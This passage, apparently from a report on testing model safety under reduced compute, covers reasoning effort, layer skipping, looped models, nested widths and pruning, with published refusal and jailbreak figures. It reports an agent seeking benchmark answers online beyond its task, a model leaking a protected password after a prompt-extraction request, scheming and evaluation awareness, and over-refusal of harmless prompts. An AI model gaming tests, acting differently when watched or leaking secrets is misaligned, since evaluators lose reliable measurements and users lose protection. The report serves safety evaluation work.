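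Tests of larger commercial models also had mixed results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with reasoning on, and repeated some tests with it off. The Claude models did better without reasoning in one jailbreak scenario. Opus 4 also did better without reasoning in tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals the developer or user would not approve of.

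OpenAI nevertheless concluded that reasoning models tended to perform best across the exercise. The two findings are compatible because reasoning models differ from other models in their training as well as in their reasoning. Their better scores therefore do not show what happens when a user turns reasoning off in one of them. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off tests this more directly.

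In one exchange from these tests, Opus 4 reasoned well but still gave a bad answer. The system prompt gave it a password to protect and a short program whose output it had to return. When a user asked it to repeat its instructions, the model identified the attack in its reasoning and worked out that the correct output was an empty string. It then explained this to the user and included the password in the explanation. A tester who scored only the reasoning would have counted this as a success.

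More reasoning can also cause harm because it takes time. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image-processing models by having them steer a simulated robot along city sidewalks and across streets. The simulation kept running while a model reasoned, so people could walk into the robot before the model chose the next move. On 36 crowded routes, raising reasoning effort above the provider's default increased the average number of collisions per run from 40.7 to 62.0.

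Collisions while the robot waited for the model rose from 34.3 to 56.1 per run, but collisions while it was carrying out an action fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, so its actions did not become more dangerous. One model, Fable, took an average of 5.8 seconds to respond at medium effort and 51.9 at the higher level. The size of the increase in collisions probably depends on how well the simulated pedestrians avoid a stationary robot, but a test that paused the simulation while the model reasoned would have missed the collisions during waiting. Xu and colleagues also report that the share of runs with no safety event fell from 0.7% to zero, but this is a difference of only two runs out of 288, so it means little.

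### Models trained to reason briefly

Long reasoning uses a lot of compute, so developers have found ways to train models to reach their answers in fewer tokens. This training changes the weights, so a tester should treat the resulting model as a new build and not assume that it behaves like the original at low effort. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained this way with their originals on three tests of safety and honesty. HarmBench measured the share of safe replies to 400 harmful requests. AgentHarm measured how much of a harmful task a model completed with tools. FaithEval measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model admitted that the supplied text did not contain the answer.

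The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to shorten the reasoning, and TokenSkip removes tokens from it. The researchers adapted DPO, a preference-training method, to try to shorten the reasoning and preserve safety.

| Version | HarmBench, safe replies | AgentHarm, harmful tasks completed | FaithEval, truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
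| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| Original, told to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% |

L1-Exact lost 10 points on HarmBench but gained 3.2 on FaithEval, so a tester who checked only truthfulness would have approved it. The AgentHarm results are harder to interpret because a model can complete more of a harmful task either because it refuses less or because it uses tools better, and because the test has only 44 underlying tasks.

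The last row is the closest to an effort setting, because the researchers changed only the system prompt. The share of safe replies fell by 5.8 points. With 400 prompts, a shift of that size would be statistically significant unless churn exceeded about 35%. The same instruction left the share of safe replies almost unchanged in two smaller models, but their shares were only 21.5% and 30.5% without it, so they had less room to fall.

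Shortening a model's reasoning does not always make it less safe, and how a developer shortens it seems to matter at least as much as the shortening itself. Zeng and colleagues tested five models made by merging the weights of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with those of another model. Two scored 75.2% on HarmBench, above the original's 71.5%, and the other three scored between 62.0% and 64.5%. Their DPO method raised the original's score to 82.2%.

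Truthfulness fell most in the smallest models. L1-Exact lowered the FaithEval score of one model with 1.5 billion parameters from 51.0% to 34.6%, and another method, Thinkless, lowered the score of a second model of that size from 53.2% to 36.4%. Both models invented answers more often when the text did not contain one, perhaps because a small model needs the extra reasoning to notice the answer is missing.

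### Results that differ from one level to the next

Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes fail tasks at higher reasoning effort that they solved at lower effort. Of 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 68 at both high and extra high effort, eight only at high, and five only at extra high. All eight models they tested failed some terminal tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

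Much of this is probably luck. When Sun and colleagues repeated a different set of coding tasks four times, such losses were about as common as you would expect by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level, a single run at each will show a loss 16% of the time and a gain 16% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals of borderline prompts, even when effort doesn't affect them. The right baseline for comparing effort levels is therefore a second run at the same level with the same degree of randomness.

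Someone seeking a harmful answer can exploit this variation whatever its cause. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, whether they are made at one level or spread across five. Access to several levels adds risk only for prompts where the success rate truly differs between levels, and testers need several replies per prompt at each level to find those prompts.

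A tester cannot certify every effort level by testing only the highest. A model with a low average unsafe-response rate at max effort may still be unsafe at low effort on the same prompts, and the reverse is also true. Gpt-oss-120b was least safe at low effort, while the largest Qwen3 model was riskier with reasoning on than off.

### When effort changes what the test measures

An agent that reasons more may also find things in its test environment that it would otherwise miss. The coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro originally let the agent read each project's history, which included the official fix for the problem. On a matched set of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 15.9% of cases at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The model still tried to look up the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and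 68.2% at extra high, and its success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

A leak in the test can inflate scores much more at high effort than at low effort, so the comparison between levels will be wrong even if each level runs in the same environment. An agent that stays within its task at low effort may also search well beyond it at high effort, so a tester should log what it tries to access at each level, including blocked attempts.

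Effort can also affect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related behavior in which the model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A rate that high is a reason to count these signs at every effort level compared, because a difference in evaluation awareness between levels can distort the safety results.

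Let a be the share of prompts on which the model recognizes a test. If its unsafe-response rate is u₁ when it recognizes one and u₂ when it does not, the measured rate is

a × u₁ + (1 − a) × u₂.

Suppose that, at both low and high effort, a model gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts it recognizes as tests and 10% of the prompts it does not. If it recognizes 20% of the test prompts at low effort and 40% at high effort, the measured rates of harmful answers are 8.4% and 6.8%. High effort looks safer, but a user whose requests do not resemble a test would get harmful answers 10% of the time at either level.

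A tester can tell that a model recognizes a test only if the model says so. A model that writes 50 tokens of reasoning has less room to mention a test than one that writes 5,000, so mentions could become more common at higher effort even if recognition does not.

Removing every reply that mentions a test is only a partial solution, because the model is likely to mention tests most often on the most artificial prompts. Each effort level would then keep a different set of prompts, and the comparison would no longer be paired. The tester can instead compare the levels only on prompts where the model voiced no suspicion at either one, and report how many prompts this excludes. If the model voices suspicion on many prompts at high effort, it is better to write more realistic ones and run both levels again. If the model shows no reasoning at low effort, the lack of such remarks is not evidence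 that it took the prompts for real requests.

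## Testing early exit and layer skipping

Early exit and layer skipping can change the number of layers used at every token, whereas a quantized build or an effort level applies to a whole reply. A tester therefore has to test the rule that picks the layers. It also matters whether the program keeps the result of the shorter computation or checks it against the full model.

### How a model stops early or skips layers

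A confidence-based early exit adds a check between layers. After layer 20, for example, the program computes the next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. If the most likely token's probability is above a threshold, such as 0.9, the program outputs that token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs another layer and checks again. Li and Harris give CALM, a 2022 method, as an example. *LoopCD* (2026) describes a different rule for looped models, in which the program stops when the activations barely change from one pass to the next.

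Neither rule includes a check for harm. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.93 after layer 20, the program outputs "Sure", even if the remaining layers would have produced a refusal.

A learned router decides separately at each layer whether to run or skip it. In SafeDepth, the system that Li and Harris built, the router's inputs are the token's activations, the layer's position and whether the token belongs to the prompt or the reply. The router computes one score for running the layer and another for skipping it, then chooses the option with the higher score. When it skips a layer, a small trained adapter approximates that layer's output.

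Skipping a layer for one token also affects later tokens. Each attention block uses numbers, called keys and values, computed for earlier tokens at the same layer. If a token skips the layer, its keys and values are missing unless the program computes them anyway, as SafeDepth does. A version of SafeDepth without this step solved 0.83% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 66.64% for the complete system.

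Self-speculative decoding also uses a shallow pass, but only to draft. The early layers propose several tokens, and the full model then checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Let q(x) be the probability that the shallow pass gives to token x, and p(x) the full model's probability. Exact verification accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

After a rejection, the program draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The total probability of outputting x is then

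min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x),

which is exactly the full model's probability.

Suppose the full model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a refusal and 0.1 to "Sure", while the shallow pass assigns 0.4 to a refusal and 0.6 to "Sure". An early exit that samples from the shallow pass would produce "Sure" 60% of the time. When the full model verifies the draft, the program accepts a drafted "Sure" one time in six, so "Sure" appears 10% of the time. The program accepts every drafted refusal and replaces every rejected "Sure" with a refusal, so refusals appear 90% of the time.

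Exact verification therefore needs no separate safety margin, although small rounding differences can still change a few replies. The output is no longer guaranteed to match the full model's if the program accepts drafted tokens that are merely close to the full model's choice. Matching the full model also doesn't show that the full model is safe. If a developer retrains a model to draft better, the result is a new build that needs its own tests.

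Early exit may become less common in ordinary models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found that newer models have less to gain from it than older ones, although larger models are generally better suited to it.

### What happened when models skipped layers

Li and Harris compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two layer-skipping versions of it, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip. On harmful WildJailbreak requests, the full model gave harmful answers 8.33% of the time, FlexiDepth 41.67% and DiffSkip 31.25%. These percentages are consistent with 8, 40 and 30 harmful answers out of 96. FlexiDepth still solved 65.66% of GSM8K problems, compared with 70.36% for the full model, so a test of ordinary skills would have shown only a modest loss.

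A version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a router that skips whole layers did even worse. Its harmful-answer rate on HarmBench was 81.13%, up from 4.40% for the original, while its GSM8K score rose slightly, from 70.74% to 72.02%. It is less clear that skipping caused this change, because Li and Harris did not test that version with the skipped layers restored.

They did run this check on FlexiDepth. They forced it to run the layers it would have skipped, while it processed the prompt, while it generated the reply, or both.

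| Layers restored | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| During the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| During generation | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| In both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

With every layer restored, FlexiDepth was about as safe as the original Llama model, so skipping layers accounts for nearly all of its loss of safety. The WildJailbreak rates are not strictly comparable, because the first appears to be based on 96 prompts and the others on 250. But the HarmBench rates all appear to be based on 159 prompts, and they show the same pattern. Restoring layers while the model processed the prompt cut the number of harmful answers from 19 to 8, while restoring them during generation instead raised it to 21.

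Restoring layers during the prompt reduced harmful answers more consistently, but it also more than doubled false refusals. The discriminability formula can roughly combine the two effects if every reply that is not harmful counts as a refusal. Using the WildJailbreak and XSTest rates, discriminability rises from 1.4 to 1.9 when layers are restored during the prompt, 2.0 when they are restored during generation and 2.9 when they are restored during both. Restoring layers in either phase alone improved the model's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests by a similar amount. The criterion was −0.36 for the prompt and 0.66 for generation, so the two options differed mainly in how readily the model refused.

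Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time, from layer 17 to 32. FlexiDepth's harmful-answer rate started at 50.0% on their prompts. Restoring layer 18 or 20 while the model processed the prompt lowered it to 21.9%, restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 left it unchanged. Restoring some other layers made the model less safe, so running more layers is not a reliable repair by itself.

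The evidence about particular layers is weaker, because the rates appear to come from only 32 prompts. A fall from 50.0% to 21.9% would then mean 7 harmful answers instead of 16. If nine answers changed from harmful to harmless and none changed the other way, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.004. But Li and Harris tried 16 layers in three ways each, and a Bonferroni correction for those 48 tests raises the p-value to 0.19. These results are not a sound basis for choosing which layers to protect in another model.

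The later layers seem to matter because recognizing harm is not enough to produce a refusal. A simple classifier could detect harmful intent from the activations at layer 16, scoring 0.946, where 0.5 is chance. Yet on 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though its activations at layer 20 indicated danger. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21 but wrote it when it skipped that layer. Such reversals were rare, as skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in only six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 other refusals did not change.

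### Training the router to avoid harmful answers

SafeDepth is meant to save computation by skipping layers without making the model less safe. Li and Harris keep the original Llama weights fixed and first train the adapters to imitate the layers they replace. They then train the router and adapters together to save computation while matching the full model's predictions.

The next stage uses complete replies. When a route leads to a harmful answer, the program changes whether one layer runs or is skipped for every prompt token, then generates the whole reply again. If the new reply is safe, the program restores the original route and tries changing that layer for one token at a time. It tries both running skipped layers and skipping layers that ran. If no single change works, it tries small combinations.

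These trials show which changes to reward. For each request, the training loss is

−log [Σ exp S(successful changes) / Σ exp S(all tested changes)],

where S is the router's score for a change. The loss falls as the router gives higher scores to changes that produced a safe reply. An extra term preserves routes that already give useful answers to harmless requests. After training, the router works without a judge or repeated attempts.

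| Measure | Full Llama | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% | 25.25% |
| Harmful answers, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 34.50% | 21.00% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
| False refusals, harmless WildJailbreak requests | 21.88% | 5.47% | 7.81% | 8.59% |
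| GSM8K accuracy | 70.36% | 65.66% | 63.28% | 66.64% |
| MMLU accuracy (general knowledge) | 66.95% | 65.52% | 63.43% | 58.79% |
| TruthfulQA score (MC2) | 53.40% | 48.49% | 45.37% | 47.13% |

SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth, including on attack sets outside its safety training, but less safe than the full model. It still answered 30.21% of the WildJailbreak requests harmfully, more than three times the full model's rate. If that rate comes from the same 96 prompts, SafeDepth gave 29 harmful answers, one fewer than DiffSkip. It also remained less truthful than the full model and reduced general knowledge further.

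Li and Harris credit the safety stage with lowering the WildJailbreak rate from 46.80% to 30.21%. The size of this effect is uncertain because the first rate appears to be based on 250 prompts and the second on 96. The fall in false refusals on XSTest, from 15.20% to 4.00%, is easier to trust because both rates appear to be based on all 250 prompts. On a fixed set of 96 requests, the safety stage increased response time by about 4.5%.

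The computation saved depends on the request. SafeDepth used 29.7% less computation than full Llama on GSM8K but 35% more on the harmful WildJailbreak requests, where its replies averaged 252 tokens instead of 123. Refusals are usually short, so a model that refuses less can use more computation overall because its answers are longer. An operator should measure computation over complete replies, because a count of skipped layers doesn't reflect reply length.

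### Stopping a looped model early

Looped models give cleaner evidence about depth, because running fewer passes changes no weights and adds no adapters. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Ouro, a looped model with four passes. Cutting Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four passes to two lowered its accuracy on 120 GSM8K problems from 77.5% to 69.2% and raised the share of harmful requests it helped with from 3.8% to 20.5%. A classifier could still detect harmful requests after a single pass, scoring 0.967 compared with 0.986 after all four.

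The model's own exit rule did not protect it. At the setting that stopped earliest, the model ran an average of 2.44 passes on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. Choosing the depth by type of request would not have helped much either. Azizi and colleagues simulated this on Ouro-1.4B with a rule that was given each prompt's correct label and used one depth for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. The rule separated the two groups about as well as a single depth for all prompts did, because the number of passes needed varied from prompt to prompt.

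Training worked better. Ordinary safety training at the last pass made Ouro-1.4B safe after one pass, but mainly by making it refuse too much, including 86.5% of harmless requests. Training at a randomly chosen pass for each example lowered that figure to 58.5%, with equally few harmful answers and no loss of GSM8K accuracy at full depth. That refusal rate would still make the one-pass setting unusable for most purposes.

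More passes do not always make a looped model safer. Ouro's developers reported in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) that more passes made its answers to plain harmful requests safer. But Wang and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded against Ouro-1.4B 29.9% of the time after one pass and 61.1% after four. Some of this increase may reflect better writing, since a model that cannot write clearly gives few usable harmful answers. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, only 58.5% of the model's one-pass replies to harmful requests were coherent.

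A model can also look safe at a particular depth because it refuses harmless prompts along with harmful ones. After Wang and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B with DPO, jailbreaks succeeded 2.7% of the time at two passes and 35.4% at four. But the model also refused 63.2% of harmless XSTest prompts at two passes, compared with 1.6% at four. Their method, SafeBridge, adds separate adjustments for passes two to four and trains them together. It reduced average jailbreak success from 50.4% to 4.6%, but the model still refused 51.6% of the harmless prompts at two passes.

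### Separating unsafe replies from broken ones

Skipping layers can make a model repeat itself. On WildJailbreak, DiffSkip fell into a loop in 91.67% of its replies and wrote an average of 1,022 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024. A looping reply can still be harmful, because the model may give dangerous instructions before it starts to repeat. A judge may also label a reply harmful when it stays on topic but contains nothing useful.

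Azizi and colleagues rejected a reply as too repetitive if more than 25% of its three-word sequences had appeared earlier in the same reply, or if more than 2% of its neighboring word pairs were the same word twice. They then calculated the rate of harmful answers among the remaining replies.

At one pass, the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking depend heavily on how a tester uses the filter. The judge labeled 55.8% of all replies harmful. Only 37.7% of replies passed the filter, and 62.2% of those were harmful, so coherent harmful answers made up 0.377 × 0.622, or about 23.5%, of all replies. A tester should report this figure alongside the share of broken replies, because it keeps every prompt in the paired comparison. At two passes, how the tester uses the filter hardly matters, because 99.2% of replies passed it.

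A repetition filter also misses text that is fluent but useless. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) studied models that take images as well as text. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, processes images with a 24-layer network and normally passes the output of the second-to-last layer to the language model. The researchers passed on the output of other layers instead, using harmless images and harmful written requests. With one early layer, the model replied that it could make a bomb from household items but gave no instructions, and the judge counted the reply as unsafe.

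Their repair, L-PPO, rewards the language model for safe replies while it receives the output of a chosen image layer. The average share of unsafe replies across all the layers fell from 50.6% to 10.5% on one set of harmful requests, but only from 62.7% to 42.4% on another. These averages include the layer the model normally uses, so they do not isolate the harm from exiting early. The earliest exits matter less in practice, because the model answered only about 25% of ordinary image questions correctly when it received the output of layers 1 to 8, compared with 74% for layers 17 to 24.

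In an earlier experiment, testing several exit layers exposed more failures than testing any single one. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, gave Llama 2 13B chat 100 requests, most of them harmful. For the first token of each reply, they sent the activations from an intermediate layer directly to the output. The ordinary model answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of the requests. Exiting at layer 25, the most effective layer, raised this only to 40%, but 55% of the requests got such a reply from at least one of the 13 layers they tried after layer 13.

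Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that different layers guard against different requests. That may be true, but some of the increase may have come from the extra attempts. Measuring how much would require a comparison with 13 randomly sampled replies from the unchanged model.

### Testing the router that users will meet

A router that can run or skip each of 32 layers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible paths for a single token. For a 50-token prompt, the number of path combinations has 482 digits. Testing every path is impossible, and testing random paths would mostly cover ones the router never takes. The tester should run the finished router on realistic prompts and use the paths it selects.

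A tester should treat each compute target as a separate setting and test every one that the operator plans to offer, including any that the system switches to automatically when it is busy. Lowering the confidence threshold or setting the router to save more computation sends tokens along different paths, and the looped models show that safety does not always change steadily with depth.

The tester should give the same prompts to three versions of the model: the original full model, the skipping model as deployed, and the skipping model with every layer forced to run. If the third version is safe and the second is not, skipping layers is the cause. If only the original is safe, the developer may have damaged the model with additional training. For self-speculative decoding, the tester can turn sampling off and compare the replies with the full model's. They should match apart from occasional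 differences due to rounding, so frequent mismatches suggest that the verification is not exact.

The prompts should include jailbreaks built against other depths as well as the usual harmful and harmless requests, because an attacker may not need access to the setting that users run. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks built against two passes succeeded 66.2% of the time at three passes, compared with 63.2% for attacks built against three passes.

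The model should finish each reply where possible, and the tester should be able to label a reply as both harmful and broken.

The log should record which layers ran for each token, with separate averages for the prompt and the reply. Suppose a prompt and its reply each have 100 tokens. One router runs all 32 layers on the prompt and 16 on the reply, while another does the reverse. Both average 24 layers per token, but FlexiDepth's results suggest that the model's rates of harmful answers and false refusals could differ greatly between the two routers. If an update to the router changes either average, earlier safety results may no longer apply, even if the total computation is the same.

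## Testing narrower sub-networks and pruned models

Early exit and layer skipping leave out whole layers. An operator can also keep every layer but run only part of each one. Nested models are trained to work this way, so their width is a setting the operator can change. But most of the safety evidence comes from pruned models, which have had parts removed after training.

### How one model contains smaller ones

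In *MatFormer*, the output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons. A block that runs m neurons computes

FFN_m(x) = Σ σ(x · a_j) b_j, summed from j = 1 to m,

where x is the token's activations, a_j and b_j are the input and output weights of neuron j, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Narrowing the block means stopping the sum early. The attention blocks stay whole in the main design, so even the narrowest model runs all of them.

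Every width includes the first eighth of the neurons, so those neurons learn at every training step. The last half learn only when training randomly picks the full width from the four, about one step in four. As a result, the front of each block ends up holding what matters most to the model's performance.

Shukla, Vemprala and colleagues (2024), in *MatMamba*, applied the same idea to a different kind of network, a state space model. They ran all four widths at every training step and minimized the average of the four losses. An operator can also slice the model at widths it wasn't trained at, such as three quarters of the full width.

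A model with 32 layers and a choice of four widths for each layer contains 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible models, and nearly all of them are untrained mixtures of widths. In a *MatFormer* language model with 850 million weights, a mixture that used 55% of the full computation lost about 1% in accuracy, compared with 2% for the trained width that fit the same budget.

*ShellElastic*, from October 2026, removes the mixtures. It divides the activations into a core and a series of outer shells, and the core never takes input from the shells. A full-width run therefore includes the exact activations of every narrower model. The model works only when cut at a boundary between shells, so the largest version, with 1.69 billion weights, contains five usable models including itself, and a tester can check all of them.

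The model widths in *ShellElastic* make different predictions even though they share activations exactly, because each width has its own output layer. On 71% of tokens, at least one narrower version gave the correct next token a higher probability than the full model did.

Released on-device models such as Google's Gemma 3n already use *MatFormer*'s nested design. Before using a published safety result for such a model as a reference, a tester should find out which size it came from, because one result for the whole family is not evidence about each size.

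### Whether safety training reaches a narrower slice

A brief search found no published test of refusal or honesty across the different widths of one nested model. For now, any answer has to rest on how the models work and on indirect evidence.

Suppose a developer trains a nested model for safety only at full width. Training can change any neuron, but a narrow slice keeps only the changes to its own neurons. For example, suppose the model's score for "Sure" is 1 higher than its score for a refusal before safety training, and training shifts the difference by 3.2 in favor of the refusal. The refusal then leads by 2.2, so its probability is 0.90. If the change is spread evenly over the feed-forward neurons, the narrowest slice gets an eighth of it, or 0.4. "Sure" still leads by 0.6 in that slice, so the probability of refusing is only 0.35.

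The result depends on where in the network the change occurs. If half of it came through the attention blocks, which run at every width, the same slice would refuse with a probability of 0.69. If all of it came through the first eighth of the neurons, the slice would keep all of it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that feed-forward layers and blocks in the middle of the network encode refusal behavior, which is some reason to worry about a design that narrows those layers.

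*ShellElastic*'s separate output layers create another gap. Safety training at full width would change the shared core but not the output layers of the narrower models. Those layers would then receive different activations from the ones they were trained on.

There is also good reason to expect safety to carry over. Full-width training updates the front neurons along with the rest, and pretraining has already put the most useful features there. *MatFormer*'s narrower models match the full model's next-token predictions more often than separately trained models of the same sizes do, by up to 11.5%. But that figure is an average over ordinary text, and two widths could predict the same token nearly every time and still differ on whether to refuse a request.

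A developer can also run safety training at several widths. If each step used a randomly chosen width, as in *MatFormer*, every step would include the front neurons. This should help but may not be enough, since similar training at several depths did not fully solve the problem in looped models.

### Refusal after pruning and distillation

Some pruning methods set individual weights to zero, and others remove whole neurons or layers. After heavy pruning, developers often use distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the original.

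Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between pruning and quantization in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They applied five compression methods to three models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness. Models quantized to 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals, but models with half their weights pruned were significantly less trustworthy.

More recent results point the same way for direct harmful requests. The table, based on results from *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), shows the share of these requests that each model refused, or the range where there are several builds of a kind.

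| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Quantized to 4 or 8 bits | 87.1–88.7% | 87.9–89.6% |
| Half of the weights zero, in any position | 77.9–80.1% | 81.9–85.9% |
| Two of every four weights zero | 59.5–68.3% | 79.4–83.8% |
| Cut down and distilled | 35.6–36.0% | 81.2% |

Both kinds of pruned build have half their weights set to zero. Requiring two zeros in every group of four weights, a pattern that some hardware can run faster, lowered Llama's refusal rate by another 12 to 18 points. The number of weights removed is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model's refusal rate will fall.

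The two distilled Llama models are especially relevant to width because one has narrower layers and the other has fewer. Their refusal rates were similarly low, at 35.6% and 36.0%, although the narrower model was much better at reasoning. Both were distilled by the same procedure, so the loss of refusals may come from distillation rather than from narrowing or removing layers. A student model trained on text with few refusals would learn little about refusing. A tester should also check whether a distilled model had any safety training of its own, since a base model would score badly whatever its width.

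An ordinary test could easily miss this loss. The narrower Llama model kept 95% of the original's score on knowledge questions. Even its combined safety score looks tolerable, at 84% of the original's. That score averages three ratios to the original model, for resisting jailbreaks, handling harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and refusing direct harmful requests:

(87.9/87.0 + 63.0/57.0 + 35.6/87.0) / 3 = 0.84.

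The 4-bit GPTQ build of the same model also had a combined score of 84%, but with the opposite pattern. It refused 88.7% of the direct requests but resisted only 37.0% of the jailbreaks. The combined score therefore doesn't distinguish between the two models.

The jailbreak scores are less reliable than the direct-request scores. When von Rad and colleagues checked the judge by hand, it was right on 8 of 13 jailbreak replies and all 13 replies to direct requests. The same underlying value, 86.97%, also appears for the original Llama on both tests and for the original Qwen on jailbreaks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it would be unwise to rely on small differences in the table.

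Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the safety score and the share of ordinary performance a model kept. With only 17 points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45. The distilled Llama models are stronger evidence that measuring performance can't replace a safety test.

Light pruning may even make jailbreaks harder. *Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 study, reports that removing 10 to 30% of the weights increased resistance to jailbreaks, while heavier compression reduced it. A lightly pruned model might resist because it follows an attacker's elaborate instructions less well, or because it refuses more often in general. Only tests with harmless prompts can separate these explanations. If narrowing a model has a similar effect, testing only the widest and narrowest versions could miss a change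 in between.

### Removing layers, then retraining

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The removal was permanent, whereas a router chooses which layers to skip for each token. The original models refused 66 to 97% of 100 unsafe XSTest prompts, and the pruned models refused 29 to 51%.

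Ordinary skills declined more. Every model lost at least 93% of its score on mathematics and on calling tools correctly, so developers would be unlikely to release one in that state. The more realistic danger comes after retraining, when the skills have partly returned and the model looks usable again.

The choice of retraining data can change the result, as in the case of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The original model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues removed 7 of its 28 layers and retrained it on a data mixture chosen by a planning program. The mixture included no safety examples. The new model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

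The average of the two success rates barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. By the formulas used earlier, discriminability fell from 1.86 to 1.55, while the criterion rose from −0.95 to 0.78. Most of the change was in how readily the model refused. A mixture with an equal share of safety examples restored the high refusal rate, including false refusals of 59% of harmless prompts.

Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases. A human check of 240 replies matched 92% of the labels, which is accurate enough for changes this large. The researchers did not check whether the answers to unsafe prompts contained harmful help, and a model this damaged may often have failed to give any.

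### Stereotypes and truthfulness after pruning

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three chat models on 12,148 BBQ questions that did not contain enough information to answer, so the right choice was always "unknown". They pruned the models with Wanda, which uses sample text to find the weights that matter least, and recorded how often each model chose the stereotyped answer.

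| Model | Original | Half of weights removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |

The middle column has the most important result. With half of its weights removed, Mistral-7B chose the stereotyped answer on more than half of the questions, far above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, so it would probably have passed a check of general language quality. Gemma's perplexity rose by 46.5% at the same level of pruning, but its stereotype rate did not change.

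The results at 70% are weaker evidence of bias. Gemma chose the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, which is what random guessing would produce. Rath and Maliakkal also report that, at this level, models became biased on 47 to 59% of the questions on which they had previously shown no bias. However, they asked each question five times and counted it as biased if even one answer was stereotyped. Five random guesses would include at least one stereotyped answer on 87% of questions. Much of this apparent bias may therefore come from models guessing because they can no longer do the task.

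Truthfulness tracks capability more closely than refusal does. In von Rad and colleagues' comparison, models that kept more of their ordinary performance also tended to keep more of their truthfulness. Llama originally scored 50.9% on TruthfulQA, and it scored 48.3 to 50.6% after losing half of its weights, with no restriction on which ones were removed. When two of every four weights had to be removed, the score fell to 9.1% with one method and 1.7% with the other. Scores that low suggest that many replies were unusable, not that the model had come to believe falsehoods. The comparison did not test honesty in the stricter sense.

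### How far pruning results apply to nested models

Pruning removes weights that a model relied on throughout training, while a nested slice is trained to work without the rest of the model. The *MatFormer* mixture lost about 1% in accuracy with 55% of the computation, whereas removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with Wanda cut its score on school mathematics from 76.8% to 19.5%. The tests and model sizes differ, but not enough to explain the whole gap. Some of the lost refusals in pruned models probably come from general damage that a nested slice would not have.

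Wanda and *MatFormer* also remove different parts of the model. Wanda removes individual weights throughout the model, including in the attention blocks. *MatFormer* always drops the neurons at the end of each feed-forward block, so anything safety training puts there is lost all at once. Setting individual weights to zero also saved no storage or time on the Apple hardware that Rath and Maliakkal used, so developers are less likely to choose that kind of pruning in practice than a nested sub-network.

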